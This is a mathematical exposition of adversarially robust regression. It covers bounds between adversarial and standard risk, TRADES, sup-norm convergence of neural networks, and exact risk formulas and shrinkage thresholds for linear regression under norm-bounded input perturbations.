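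In regression the mass sits on pairs (x, y), so the definition has to specify what happens to y when x moves.

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) assigns an infinite cost to any change in y, so each moved input keeps its original response. At order ∞, the worst expected squared error is then P_r, because the adversary can move each input by up to r and choose the move based on y. Liu and colleagues proved a version of this equality in 2024 for continuous losses and estimators on bounded data.

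A finite order limits only an average of the distances moved, so the worst case is an upper bound on P_r.

Stefansson and colleagues derive the attack of finite order k for a linear estimator on n data points. The adversary chooses how far to perturb each point, and the average k-th power of these distances cannot exceed r^k. Suppose there are two points with absolute prediction errors of 1 and 3, a unit perturbation can change either prediction by 1, and r = 1. At order ∞, the adversary can perturb both points by 1, so the worst average squared error is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10. At order 2, it can raise the average to 10.47 by perturbing the point with the smaller error by about 0.45 and the other by about 1.34. Below order 2, the worst squared error is infinite unless the estimator is constant, because the adversary can move a tiny amount of mass very far, and the squared error grows faster with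 distance than the k-th power does.

Another common assumption is that the distribution of inputs changes but the conditional distribution of Y given X stays the same, so an input at x' has mean response f*(x'). If f̂ and f* are continuous and the noise variance σ² is constant, the worst prediction error over an order-∞ ball is S_r + σ².

This quantity does not bound P_r. If f̂ = f*, it equals σ² for every distribution of inputs, whereas P_r is at least R_r + σ². Peng and Yang cite earlier proofs that a Wasserstein worst case bounds P_r, but they define the distributional risk with the conditional distribution of Y held fixed. If that means the response follows the new input, the bound fails in this example, because it holds only when the moved input keeps its original response.

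**The response can change too.** Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, put the ball around the joint distribution of X and Y and count changes in y as part of the distance. This allows for target data with a slightly different regression function, such as a housing market where prices have risen since the model was trained. If the distance is the largest change in any coordinate, including y, an order-∞ adversary can also push the response up to r away from the prediction. The worst squared error at a pair becomes

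(|Y − m_r(X)| + v_r(X) + r)².

The units of Y now matter, because the same r limits the changes in area and in price.

### Perturbations that leave f* unchanged

When a seller overstates the area, the flat's value stays the same, but f*(x') differs from f*(x) because larger flats are worth more. A stricter kind of attack uses only perturbations with f*(x') = f*(x). For example, the seller might alter the listing's reference number, which a good model would ignore because it has no bearing on the mean price.

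*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies such attacks for a linear regression function f*(x) = ⟨θ*, x⟩, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. A perturbation δ is called consistent there if ⟨θ*, δ⟩ = 0, that is, if δ is orthogonal to θ*. The idea comes from images, where an imperceptible change should not change the correct label.

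Under consistent perturbations, f*(X) and f*(X') are equal, so measuring the error against either gives the same risk. The true function has zero risk at every radius. The attacker has fewer perturbations to choose from than under R_r or S_r, so the restricted risk cannot exceed either.

Donhauser and colleagues derive an exact formula for Euclidean perturbations and independent standard normal inputs. Let p be the size of the coefficient error in the direction of θ*, and o the length of the part of the estimated coefficient vector at right angles to θ*. Without an attack, the prediction error is normal with variance p² + o². The attack adds up to r·o to its absolute value, because only the perpendicular part responds to a consistent perturbation. Squaring and averaging gives

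p² + (1 + r²)o² + 2r√(2/π)·o·√(p² + o²).

For instance, let θ* = (1, 0), let the estimated coefficients be (0.9, 0.3) and take r = 0.5. Then p = 0.1 and o = 0.3. The standard risk is 0.1, and consistent perturbations raise it to 0.198. If the attacker can move the input in any direction, S_r is 0.205 and R_r is 0.564. Most of the increase in R_r comes from perturbations along the first coordinate, which also change f*.

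Constructing a consistent perturbation requires the direction of θ*, which the statistician normally doesn't know. Donhauser and colleagues point out that training against such perturbations would effectively reveal this direction and, without noise, recover the true function. They therefore train without perturbations and use consistent ones only for evaluation.

The restriction can also remove the attack. If there is only one input and f* is strictly increasing, no two points have the same value of f*, so the restricted risk equals R_0 at every radius. A price model that used only floor area would then show no added risk, even if small errors in the reported area changed its predictions drastically.

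## Bounds between adversarial risk and L2 risk

An estimator can have a high adversarial risk because its predictions are inaccurate to begin with, or because they change too much when someone moves the input. R_0 measures the inaccuracy. The half-range v_r(x), half the difference between the highest and lowest predictions in the ball, measures the change. Together they fix R_r to within a constant factor, whatever the estimator, the regression function and the radius:

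max(√R_0, √E[v_r(X)²]) ≤ √R_r ≤ √R_0 + 2√E[v_r(X)²].

### Accuracy and stability

The lower bound has two parts. R_r is at least R_0 because the ball contains X itself. R_r is also at least E[v_r(X)²] because the worst absolute error at x is |f*(x) − m_r(x)| + v_r(x), which is at least v_r(x).

For the upper bound, compare the prediction at the altered input with the prediction at the original one. For any x' in the ball,

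|f̂(x') − f*(x)| ≤ |f̂(x) − f*(x)| + |f̂(x') − f̂(x)|.

Both predictions lie between the lowest and highest predictions in the ball, which differ by 2v_r(x), so the last term is at most 2v_r(x). The worst absolute error is therefore at most |f̂(x) − f*(x)| + 2v_r(x). By Minkowski's inequality, the root mean square of this sum is at most the sum of the two terms' root mean squares, which gives the bound.

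Low adversarial risk therefore requires both accurate predictions and predictions that change little within the ball. A constant estimate has v_r = 0 at every radius but is usually inaccurate. The estimator with spikes at e^n points has R_0 = 0 but a half-range of 1/2 around every input once r reaches e^(−n). If M is the larger of √R_0 and √E[v_r(X)²], then √R_r lies between M and 3M, so R_r tends to zero exactly when R_0 and E[v_r(X)²] both do.

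As a numerical check, suppose X is uniform on [0,1], f*(x) = x, the estimate has half the correct slope, and r = 0.2. Then R_0 is 0.0208 and E[v_r(X)²] is 0.0083, so the bounds on R_r are 0.0208 and 0.107. The actual value of R_r is 0.0558.

The factor of 2 in the upper bound accounts for predictions at one end of their range. In the spike example, almost every unperturbed prediction is 0, the lowest value in its ball, and the attacker can raise it by the full range of 1, so R_r = 1, which equals the upper bound. If the unperturbed prediction is always at the midpoint, as it is for a linear estimator away from the edges of the domain, the attacker can move it by only half the range, and the bound holds without the factor of 2.

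Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers. They replace R_0 with the excess error rate, the amount by which a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest achievable without an attack, and the half-range with the probability that the classifier assigns both labels somewhere in the ball around X. The excess error rate under attack, measured from the same minimum, lies between half the sum of these two numbers and the whole sum. The lower bound contains the factor one half because an attacker who can reach both labels can always produce the wrong one, whereas the best classifier without an attack is wrong at such an input at most half the time. Each such input therefore adds at least one half to the excess. In regression, by contrast, a small change in the prediction can increase the loss very little.

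### Lipschitz estimators

Finding the half-range at every input can be hard. A cruder bound needs only a limit on how steep f̂ is. Suppose that, for every training sample, the prediction changes by at most L per unit of distance, measured in the norm that defines the ball. Then |f̂(x') − f̂(x)| is at most Lr, and the same steps give

R_r ≤ (√R_0 + Lr)².

The bound is exact for the flat-price model if every flat has the same error of 10. With L = 10 and r = 0.5, the bound gives (10 + 5)² = 225, the worst squared error found earlier.

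Expanding the square gives R_r − R_0 ≤ 2Lr√R_0 + L²r², which bounds the risk an attack can add. When R_0 is positive and r is small, the first term dominates, so the same perturbation can increase the risk of an inaccurate estimator more than that of an accurate one with the same L.

The Lipschitz bound can be far too loose, because L depends on the steepest part of f̂ even if few inputs fall near it. Suppose f̂ rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 0.001 and is constant elsewhere. Then L = 1000, and at r = 0.01 the bound allows √R_r to exceed √R_0 by up to 10. But the half-range v_r(X) is at most 1/2, and for uniform inputs it is positive with probability at most 0.021. E[v_r(X)²] is therefore at most 0.00525, and the two-sided bound allows √R_r to exceed √R_0 by at most 0.145.

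### The TRADES objective

TRADES, a training method for robust classifiers that dates from 2019, combines the same two ingredients in a single objective. It adds the ordinary prediction error to a penalty for changes in the prediction within the ball. With squared error and equal weights, the objective is

T = E[(f̂(X) − Y)²] + E[sup over x' in B(X, r) of (f̂(x') − f̂(X))²].

Peng and Yang, who call TRADES one of the most effective defences in practice, prove that T tracks the adversarial risk up to constants:

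(T − σ²)/5 ≤ R_r ≤ 2(T − σ²).

Let k_r(x) be the largest value of |f̂(x') − f̂(x)| over x' in the ball. The ordinary prediction error is R_0 + σ², so T − σ² = R_0 + E[k_r(X)²].

The upper bound starts from the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². The worst absolute error at x is at most |f̂(x) − f*(x)| + k_r(x). Squaring, applying the inequality and averaging gives

R_r ≤ 2R_0 + 2E[k_r(X)²] = 2(T − σ²).

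For the lower bound, k_r(x) is at most the full range 2v_r(x), so R_r ≥ E[v_r(X)²] ≥ E[k_r(X)²]/4. One fifth of R_r is at least R_0/5, and the other four fifths are at least (4/5) × E[k_r(X)²]/4 = E[k_r(X)²]/5. Adding these shows that R_r is at least (T − σ²)/5.

Neither constant can be improved. Let f* be zero and let f̂ alternate between 1 and −1 so quickly that every ball contains both values. The squared error is then 1 with or without an attack, so R_0 = R_r = 1. But an attacker can change any prediction by 2, so E[k_r(X)²] = 4 and T − σ² = 5 = 5R_r. TRADES penalises this estimator for changes that do not increase its worst error. For the other constant, suppose an estimator's error always equals k_r and an attacker can move its prediction a further k_r away from f*. Then R_r = 2(T − σ²).

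Unlike R_r, T does not involve f*. A tester can estimate it from test pairs by averaging the squared prediction errors and the largest squared changes in prediction. The variance σ² is the same for every estimator, so it does not affect which one has the lowest T.

The bounds also limit the adversarial risk of an estimator chosen by minimising T. Suppose g_T has the lowest T in some set of fixed functions, and g is any other function in the set. Then R_r(g_T) ≤ 2(T(g_T) − σ²) ≤ 2(T(g) − σ²) ≤ 10 R_r(g), so the adversarial risk of g_T is at most ten times the lowest in the set. This guarantee is for the exact value of T, and a network that minimises T on a finite training sample also has sampling error.

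The loss is much smaller in the example with f*(x) = x. For an estimate with slope a, T − σ² equals (1 − a)²/12 + a²r², which is lowest at a = 1/(1 + 12r²). At r = 0.3 this slope is 0.48 and its adversarial risk is 0.0807, close to the minimum of 0.0804. At r = 0.2 the slope is 0.68 and the adversarial risk is 0.0489, compared with 0.04 for the true function. TRADES flattens the estimate at r = 0.2, even though this raises R_r, because T leaves out the interaction between the original error and the change in prediction.

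### Separating the estimator from the regression function

The bounds so far go from x to x' through f̂(x). Going through f*(x') instead separates the part of the adversarial risk that depends on the estimator from the part that depends only on f*:

|f̂(x') − f*(x)| ≤ |f̂(x') − f*(x')| + |f*(x') − f*(x)|.

Squaring, taking the supremum and averaging gives

R_r ≤ 2S_r + 2E[sup over x' in B(X, r) of (f*(x') − f*(X))²].

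Here S_r is the localized sup-norm risk, which measures the error against the true function at the altered input. The last expectation, written R_r(f*), is the adversarial risk of f* itself. The choice of estimator affects only S_r.

Peng and Yang show that if f* is in a Hölder class with smoothness β, then |f*(x') − f*(x)| is at most a constant times r^min(1,β), so R_r(f*) is at most a constant times r^(2 min(1,β)). Smoothness beyond β = 1 does not increase the exponent of r, since even f*(x) = x, which has derivatives of every order, changes by r when the input moves by r.

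The decomposition gives only an upper bound, which can be loose. For the half-slope estimate at r = 0.3, S_r is 0.0538 and R_r(f*) is 0.09, so the bound is 0.288, while R_r is 0.0808. The estimate's error at the altered input partly cancels the change in the true function's value.

Swapping the roles of f*(x) and f*(x') gives an inequality in the other direction, and by Minkowski's inequality the two together become

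|√R_r − √S_r| ≤ √R_r(f*).

If f* is continuous and r shrinks to zero as the sample grows, R_r tends to zero exactly when S_r does. At a fixed radius this equivalence can fail, because R_r(f*) stays positive unless f* is constant.

The variation of f* also gives a lower bound on the adversarial sup-norm risk, because no estimator can have a smaller risk than the midpoint function that Peng and Yang identified in 2024. If f* has a jump, this bound does not vanish as r shrinks, because some neighbourhood always contains points on both sides of the jump. The adversarial L2 risk can tend to zero with r even when f* has a jump. For the step function considered earlier, R_r(f*) is 2r.

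### The limit as the radius shrinks

By the two-sided bound, R_r approaches R_0 as r falls to zero whenever R_0 is finite and E[v_r(X)²] tends to zero.

For every bounded continuous estimator, R_r tends to R_0 as r shrinks to zero. Suppose f̂ is continuous and lies between −B and B for every training sample. By continuity, the predictions in B(x, r) converge to f̂(x) as r shrinks, so the half-range v_r(x) tends to zero at every x. The half-range also never exceeds B, so by the dominated convergence theorem E[v_r(X)²] tends to zero, and therefore R_r tends to R_0.

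The argument only requires the estimator to be continuous at almost every input. A regression tree, for example, splits the domain into boxes and predicts a constant in each, so its predictions jump at the boundaries. If the inputs have a density, these boundaries have probability zero, so R_r still tends to R_0 as long as the predictions are bounded.

R_r also tends to R_0 as r tends to zero when f̂ has isolated spikes. Let f* be zero, let X be uniform on [0,1], and let f̂ equal 1 at n points and 0 elsewhere. Then R_0 is zero. An attacker can cause an error of 1 only if the input lies within r of a spike, which has probability at most 2nr, so R_r ≤ 2nr, which tends to zero with r. With 100 spikes and r = 0.0001, the adversarial risk is at most 0.02.

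If f̂ instead has a spike at every rational number, R_0 is still zero because the rationals have total probability zero. But every interval of positive length contains a rational number, so an attacker with any positive radius can cause an error of 1 at every input, and R_r equals 1 for every r > 0. This f̂ is discontinuous everywhere, and its half-range is 1/2 at every input and every positive radius.

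All of these limits keep the estimator fixed while r shrinks. In Peng and Yang's example with about e^n spikes, the estimator changes with the sample size n. For any fixed n, R_r is at most about 2re^n, so it tends to zero with r. But if r = e^(−n), R_r stays at 1 as n grows, even though R_0 is zero.

The same problem occurs with continuous estimators. If we replace each spike with a triangular bump of height 1 and width e^(−2n), the bumps together cover a fraction of about e^(−n) of the interval, so R_0 is at most about e^(−n) and tends to zero as n grows. An attacker with radius e^(−n) can still reach the top of a bump from any input, so R_r is still 1. The estimator is bounded for each n, but its slope reaches 2e^(2n).

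A condition on the slope rules out such examples. If f̂ has Lipschitz constant L_n at sample size n and the radius is r_n, then √R_r exceeds √R_0 by at most L_n r_n, so the difference vanishes when L_n r_n tends to zero. Hou and colleagues, and Peng and Yang, prove that some estimators that fit noisy training data exactly have the same kind of gap as the bumps.

### The largest error in the domain

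A statistician can also rule out narrow spikes by controlling the largest error anywhere in the domain. Write

G = sup over x in [0,1]^d of (f̂(x) − f*(x))²

for the squared sup-norm error. S_r takes the largest squared error in a ball instead of the whole cube, so S_r ≤ E[G]. Combined with the decomposition, this gives

R_r ≤ 2E[G] + 2R_r(f*).

An estimator that converges to f* in the sup norm therefore has low adversarial risk whenever f* itself does.

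A bound in the other direction holds if the input density is at least some μ > 0 throughout the cube. For a fixed training sample, the squared error reaches its maximum G at some point z. If a new input X falls within r of z, then z lies in the ball around X, so the attacker can produce the squared error G. S_r is therefore at least the average, over training samples, of G times the probability that X falls within r of z.

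That probability is at least μ times the volume of the part of B(z, r) inside the cube. The volume is smallest when z is at a corner, where only one of the ball's 2^d equal pieces lies inside. For r ≤ 1, this piece is a cube of volume r^d under the ℓ∞ norm. For two inputs and the Euclidean norm, it is a quarter disc of area πr²/4. In general its volume is a constant times r^d, so

c·r^d·E[G] ≤ S_r ≤ E[G],

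where c depends on μ, the norm and the number of inputs. If no point attains the largest error, a point with almost the largest error serves equally well.

*Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) proves the lower bound for continuous errors. The bound implies that, for a fixed radius and number of inputs, S_r tends to zero exactly when E[G] does. If the radius shrinks, S_r can tend to zero while E[G] does not. For example, an estimator with one spike of height 1 has G = 1 for every n, but S_r is at most 2r when there is one uniformly distributed input.

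The lower bound weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. With uniform inputs, the ℓ∞ norm and r = 0.1, it implies that E[G] is at most 10 times S_r for one input and at most 10 billion times S_r for ten. A single spike at a corner of the cube attains the maximum ratio in each case, so no better general bound exists.

Imaizumi uses the link to train neural networks that converge in the sup norm, which earlier theory had not established for networks fitted by least squares. The method first builds a preliminary estimate Ŷ(x) of the response at every point, for example by averaging the responses of the nearest training inputs. It then chooses the network f that minimises

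(1/n) Σ_i sup over x' in B(X_i, r) of (Ŷ(x') − f(x'))².

This is a sample version of S_r with Ŷ in place of the unknown f*. When the network has a small S_r, the lower bound implies that its sup-norm error is also small. The radius can stay fixed as n grows, so the factor r^(−d) does not affect the rate of convergence. For Hölder functions, the expected squared sup-norm error falls at the best possible rate, n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors.

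When adversarial training perturbs the input, the target has to change with it. Ordinary adversarial training keeps the target at Y_i, minimising a sample version of the output-aware risk P_r. Imaizumi shows that, for some choice of regression function, noise, input distribution and radius, the trained estimator's squared L2 error stays above a positive constant with probability at least one half, however large the sample is. In the earlier comparison of the three risks at r = 0.3, the constant estimate had a lower P_r than the true function, so minimising P_r can lead away from f*.

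The guarantee for the corrected method requires a preliminary estimate Ŷ that already converges to f* in the sup norm, and the network's error bound includes Ŷ's squared sup-norm error multiplied by r^(−2d). The theorem shows that a network can match the convergence rate of a good classical estimator, but not that it can improve on that rate. At r = 1/8, the radius in Imaizumi's simulations, r^(−2d) is 64 for one input variable and about 4.4 trillion for seven, so with many input variables the bound gives little information about accuracy at realistic sample sizes.

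The simulations compare least squares, adversarial training and adversarial training with the correction. Each method trains a three-layer network on 400 to 1,600 data points, for regression functions with one, two and seven inputs. With the correction, the sup-norm error fell steadily as the sample grew in nearly all cases. Adversarial training without it did as well in some cases and worse in others, and the error of least squares generally fell more slowly or not at all. Imaizumi approximated the sup-norm error by the largest error at 10,000 random points. With seven inputs, that is roughly as many points as a grid with four values per input, so the approximation could miss a narrow spike in the error.

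## An exact formula for linear regression

The bounds in the previous section determine R_r only up to constant factors. When the regression function and the estimator are both linear, R_r has an exact formula, which shows how strong an attack must be before the true function is no longer the best estimate.

In linear regression, f*(x) = x·w0 and f̂(x) = x·w, where w0 and w are vectors of d coefficients and the dot is the inner product. Inputs can take any value here, so no ball is cut off at the edge of a cube.

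### The dual norm

An attacker who moves x to x + δ changes the prediction by δ·w. The largest change available per unit of radius is the dual norm of w:

‖w‖_dual = sup over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of δ·w.

The dual norm of w depends on the norm that limits δ. Take w = (3, −4). Under the ℓ2 norm, the most damaging unit perturbation points along w, so δ = (0.6, −0.8) and the dual norm is 5. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change both coordinates by 1 and picks δ = (1, −1), which gives 7. Under ℓ1, the attacker does best to change only the coordinate whose coefficient is larger in absolute value, which gives 4. In general, the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other.

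The error at the altered input is

(x + δ)·w − x·w0 = x·(w − w0) + δ·w.

The last term can take any value between −r‖w‖_dual and r‖w‖_dual. The attacker gives it the same sign as x·(w − w0), so

sup over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ((x + δ)·w − x·w0)² = (|x·(w − w0)| + r‖w‖_dual)².

This is the midpoint formula again. The midpoint is the unperturbed prediction x·w, and the half-range is r‖w‖_dual at every input.

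### Averaging over normal inputs

Now let X be normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The unperturbed error Z = X·(w − w0) is then also normal with mean zero. Its variance is (w − w0)ᵀΣ(w − w0), usually written ‖w − w0‖²_Σ, and this variance is the standard risk R_0 of the estimate w. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is c0 = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, so E|Z| = c0‖w − w0‖_Σ. Squaring |Z| + r‖w‖_dual and averaging gives

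R_r = ‖w − w0‖²_Σ + 2c0·r‖w − w0‖_Σ‖w‖_dual + r²‖w‖²_dual.

Xing and colleagues derive this formula for ℓ2 attacks, and in *Robust Linear Regression* (2023), Scetbon and Dohmatob derive it for every norm. The first term is R_0. The last is the squared half-range, which an attacker adds even when w = w0. The middle term appears because the attacker pushes each prediction further in the direction of its existing error.

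The earlier example has w0 = (1, 0), w = (0.9, 0.3), Σ = I (the identity matrix, meaning uncorrelated inputs with variance 1) and an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5. The three terms of the formula are then 0.1, 0.239 and 0.225, which add up to the 0.564 given there. An ℓ∞ attack of the same radius raises the dual norm from 0.949 to 1.2 and the risk to 0.763.

Only the constant c0 depends on the inputs being normal. For other input distributions, E|Z|/√E[Z²] replaces c0. This ratio never exceeds 1 and may vary with w. For a single centred uniform input, it is √3/2 ≈ 0.866.

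### When shrinking the coefficients helps

Suppose Σ = I, ‖w0‖2 = 1 and the attack is in the ℓ2 norm. Among all w of a given length, the one closest to w0 points in the same direction, so the best estimate has the form w = a·w0. For a between 0 and 1,

R_r = (1 − a)² + 2c0·r·a(1 − a) + a²r².

Lowering a from 1 to 1 − ε reduces the half-range by εr at every input, but it also introduces an error of average size c0ε. To first order, R_r changes by 2rε(c0 − r). Shrinking therefore raises the risk when r is below c0, about 0.80, and lowers it when r is above. Between c0 and 1/c0, setting the derivative to zero gives

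a = (1 − c0·r) / (1 − 2c0·r + r²).

This reaches zero at r = 1/c0, about 1.25. Beyond that radius the best linear estimate ignores the input.

| Radius r | Best a | R_r at best a | R_r of w0 | R_0 at best a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.060 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.899 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| 1.1 | 0.269 | 0.967 | 1.210 | 0.534 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.690 | 1.000 |

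Xing and colleagues obtain the same thresholds, and their simulations with ten inputs and 10,000 observations match the theoretical curves. Near the lower threshold, the gain is modest. At r = 1, the best estimate lowers the adversarial risk by 10% but raises the standard risk from 0 to a quarter of the variance of f*(X).

A radius of 0.8 lets an attacker move the true function's prediction by up to 0.8 of its standard deviation, which is a large change. But with 100 standardised inputs, a typical X has length about 10, so the perturbation is only 8% of that length.

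When the inputs have unequal variances or are correlated, the best estimate shrinks some coefficients more than others. For ℓ2 attacks, Xing and colleagues prove that it always has the form

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σw0,

with λ = 0 giving w0 and λ = ∞ giving the zero vector. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ‖w‖2² to the squared error, has the same solution when the data are unlimited. The true coefficients are best up to the radius c0‖w0‖2/√(w0ᵀΣ⁻¹w0), and zero is best from the radius √(w0ᵀΣ²w0)/(c0√(w0ᵀΣw0)). In between, λ solves

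λ(1 + c0·r‖w(λ)‖2/s) = r² + c0·r·s/‖w(λ)‖2, where s = ‖w(λ) − w0‖_Σ.

The one-dimensional example with uniform inputs fits the same pattern. The input's standard deviation is 1/√12 and the ratio replacing c0 is √3/2, so the thresholds are 1/4 and 1/3, as found earlier.

With two uncorrelated inputs of variance 4 and 1/4 and equal true coefficients of 1/√2, the thresholds are about 0.55 and 2.44. At r = 1.35 the solution is λ = 1, which keeps 80% of the first coefficient and 20% of the second. Both coefficients make the estimate equally vulnerable to an ℓ2 attack, but removing the second reduces accuracy much less than removing the first. The adversarial risk is 1.29, compared with 1.83 for w0 and 1.75 for the best estimate that shrinks both coefficients by the same factor.

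### Two approximations

Solving for λ isn't always necessary. With s = ‖w − w0‖_Σ and D = ‖w‖_dual, the adversarial risk is R_r = s² + 2c0·r·s·D + r²D². Scetbon and Dohmatob replace c0 with 1, which gives the perfect square (s + rD)². This square is at least R_r and at most 2/(1 + c0) ≈ 1.112 times R_r, with the largest ratio at s = rD. Minimising it therefore gives an adversarial risk within about 11% of the lowest possible, for any norm and any covariance matrix.

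Dropping the middle term instead leaves s² + r²D². R_r is at least this large, and at most 1 + c0 ≈ 1.80 times as large because 2s·rD is at most s² + r²D². A second paper with the main title *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) uses this approximation to choose the penalty explicitly. For ℓ2 attacks, minimizing this approximation amounts to ridge regression with λ = r². The approximation also equals the TRADES objective from the previous section minus σ², because an attacker can change a linear prediction by exactly rD. For linear estimators and normal inputs, the guarantee for TRADES therefore improves from the general factor of ten to 1.80.

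R_r is convex in w for every norm, because the worst absolute error |x·(w − w0)| + r‖w‖_dual is convex and never negative, so squaring and averaging it preserve convexity. Xing and colleagues prove the ℓ2 case with a longer argument. Scetbon and Dohmatob incorrectly call R_r non-convex in w, and use this as part of the motivation for their approximation.

### Measuring the error against Y

Suppose the noise is normal with variance σ² and independent of X. The unperturbed prediction error X·w − Y is then normal with variance s² + σ², and the same derivation gives the output-aware risk

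P_r = s² + σ² + 2c0·r·D·√(s² + σ²) + r²D².

Under this measure, some shrinkage is best at every positive radius. In the earlier example, with Σ = I, ‖w0‖2 = 1 and w = a·w0, lowering a from 1 to 1 − ε again reduces the half-range in proportion to ε. But √(s² + σ²) = √(ε² + σ²) exceeds σ by only about ε²/(2σ), which is negligible for small ε, so P_r falls by about 2rε(c0σ + r).

The difference comes from the error that exists before the attack. Under R_r, an estimate equal to w0 has no error for the attacker to amplify. Any departure from w0 creates an error at almost every input, and the attacker always pushes in the direction of that error. Under P_r, the noise has already created an error at every input. A slight departure from w0 increases that error about as often as it reduces it, so the average size of the error barely changes.

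*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the best shrinkage factor a under P_r for Σ = I. With σ = 1 and r = 0.5, its equations give a ≈ 0.517, which lowers P_r from 2.05 to 1.76 but raises R_r from 0.25 to 0.50. Even at r = 0.1, the best a is about 0.92. The zero vector becomes best at r = 1/(c0√(1 + σ²)), about 0.89 here, compared with 1.25 under R_r.

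Xing and colleagues remark that the two risks have similar properties when the noise is normal. Both are convex and favour a shrunken estimate under strong attacks. When there is noise, however, only R_r has their lower threshold, because P_r has no range of positive radii in which w0 is best. If σ = 0, the equations of Javanmard and colleagues reduce to the formula above for a, and the threshold at c0 returns.

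### The adversarial training objective

Adversarial training of a linear model minimises the sample version of P_r. With training pairs (x_i, y_i), the objective is

(1/n) Σ_i (|y_i − x_i·w| + r‖w‖_dual)².

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) uses this form. It is exact for every ℓp attack, needs no assumption about how the data arose, and replaces a search over n perturbations with one convex problem in w. Expanding the square gives the mean squared residual plus 2r‖w‖_dual times the mean absolute residual plus r²‖w‖²_dual. Training against an attack therefore penalises large coefficients, and does so more heavily when the model fits badly.

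For ℓ∞ attacks the penalty involves the ℓ1 norm, as in the lasso, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖_1 to the squared error. Ribeiro and colleagues find that ℓ∞ adversarial training, like the lasso, sets some coefficients exactly to zero. They compared the methods on data from 442 diabetes patients, using ten input variables to predict a measure of disease progression. The ridge regression coefficients shrank gradually as the penalty grew, whereas under ℓ2 adversarial training they all dropped suddenly to zero at a radius of about 0.3.

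A short calculation explains the collapse. Moving w slightly away from zero in a direction v changes the objective at a rate of 2r‖v‖_dual times the mean of |y_i|, minus 2v·g, where g is the average of y_i·x_i. The zero vector is therefore a minimiser exactly when

r ≥ ‖g‖ / ((1/n) Σ_i |y_i|),

with ‖g‖ in the attacker's norm. For ℓ2 attacks, normal inputs and unlimited noiseless data, the right-hand side is the upper threshold of Xing and colleagues.

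Minimising the objective chooses w but does not evaluate R_r. As with neural networks, the minimised value can be too low because w depends on the training pairs. If the model fits every training response exactly, the objective equals r²‖w‖²_dual, however inaccurate the model is elsewhere. Adversarial training itself selects such a model when there are more coefficients than observations and the radius is small enough. The objective also tends to P_r as n grows with w fixed. Unlimited data at r = 0.5 and σ = 1 therefore lead to a = 0.517, although w0 has half the adversarial risk R_r.

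Under the normal model, the closed form lets a tester estimate P_r for a fitted ŵ without simulating any attack. The tester can estimate P_r from the dual norm of ŵ and the mean squared error on fresh test pairs, which estimates s² + σ². Estimating R_r also requires a separate estimate of σ².

To recover w0, the statistician can let r shrink as n grows. Stefansson and colleagues bound the average squared error of the fitted values at the training inputs. With normal noise and bounded inputs, a radius of order n^(−1/2) gives an error of the same order. If w0 is sparse and the inputs satisfy a further condition, the error under ℓ∞ training is of order 1/n. Unlike the lasso's penalty, the radius can be set without knowing or estimating σ, because the correlation between noise and inputs and the mean absolute residual both scale with σ, so σ cancels.

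Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses stochastic gradient descent, which fits the model one observation at a time by moving w in the direction that reduces the current pair's loss. For ordinary least squares without noise, a small enough constant step size brings w steadily closer to w0. Sabelli shows that no constant step size guarantees this for ℓ2 adversarial least squares. This is because the ordinary loss at w0 is zero for every pair, so the updates stop, whereas the adversarial loss is positive for any nonzero w and single pairs keep changing w. When w does converge, the limit is again a ridge solution.

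### The trade-off between standard and adversarial risk

The true coefficients minimise both the standard risk and R_r at small radii, but when the responses are noisy, no coefficients minimise both the standard risk and P_r at any positive radius.

Javanmard and colleagues study the conflict under P_r. Their inputs are independent standard normal variables, the attack is in the ℓ2 norm, and they compare P_r with the ordinary prediction error R_0 + σ². They first ask what any linear estimate could achieve with unlimited data. An estimate is Pareto optimal if no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. All the Pareto optimal estimates are shrunken versions of w0. In their main example the signal and the noise have equal variance and the test radius is 0.5. After rescaling both variances to 1, the formulas give:

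| Slope a | Prediction error R_0 + σ² | Output-aware risk P_r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.517 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Shrinking from 1 to 0.8 reduces the adversarial risk by 0.20 and adds 0.04 to the prediction error. Shrinking further to 0.517 reduces the adversarial risk by only another 0.09 and adds another 0.19 to the prediction error.

They then analyse adversarial training on finite data, letting the number of observations n and the number of inputs d grow with n/d fixed. In this regime the estimation error of ŵ need not vanish, so results for fixed d do not apply. They use a theorem about Gaussian processes to reduce the training problem, which has d unknown coefficients, to an optimisation over five numbers. Its solution gives the limits of the estimation error and the length of ŵ, and both risks follow from these by the closed form. Simulations with 1,000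 inputs agree closely with the predictions.

The radius used in training can differ from the radius of the attack at test time. Varying the training radius gives a curve of achievable standard and adversarial risks, which approaches the Pareto optimal curve as n/d increases. With little data, adversarial training can lower both risks. When n/d is below 1, a small or moderate training radius reduces the standard risk, because the penalty on large coefficients also reduces their sampling error. At n/d = 10, the standard risk is nearly flat at first as the training radius grows, then rises quickly. So when adversarial training improves ordinary accuracy, the sample size may explain the improvement better than the attack does.

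The training radius also affects where the risk peaks as d increases relative to n. The standard risk of least squares peaks where d equals n and then falls, a pattern known as double descent. Javanmard and colleagues find the same pattern under adversarial training. With a small training radius the peak stays near d = n, and with a larger one it moves to higher values of d/n.

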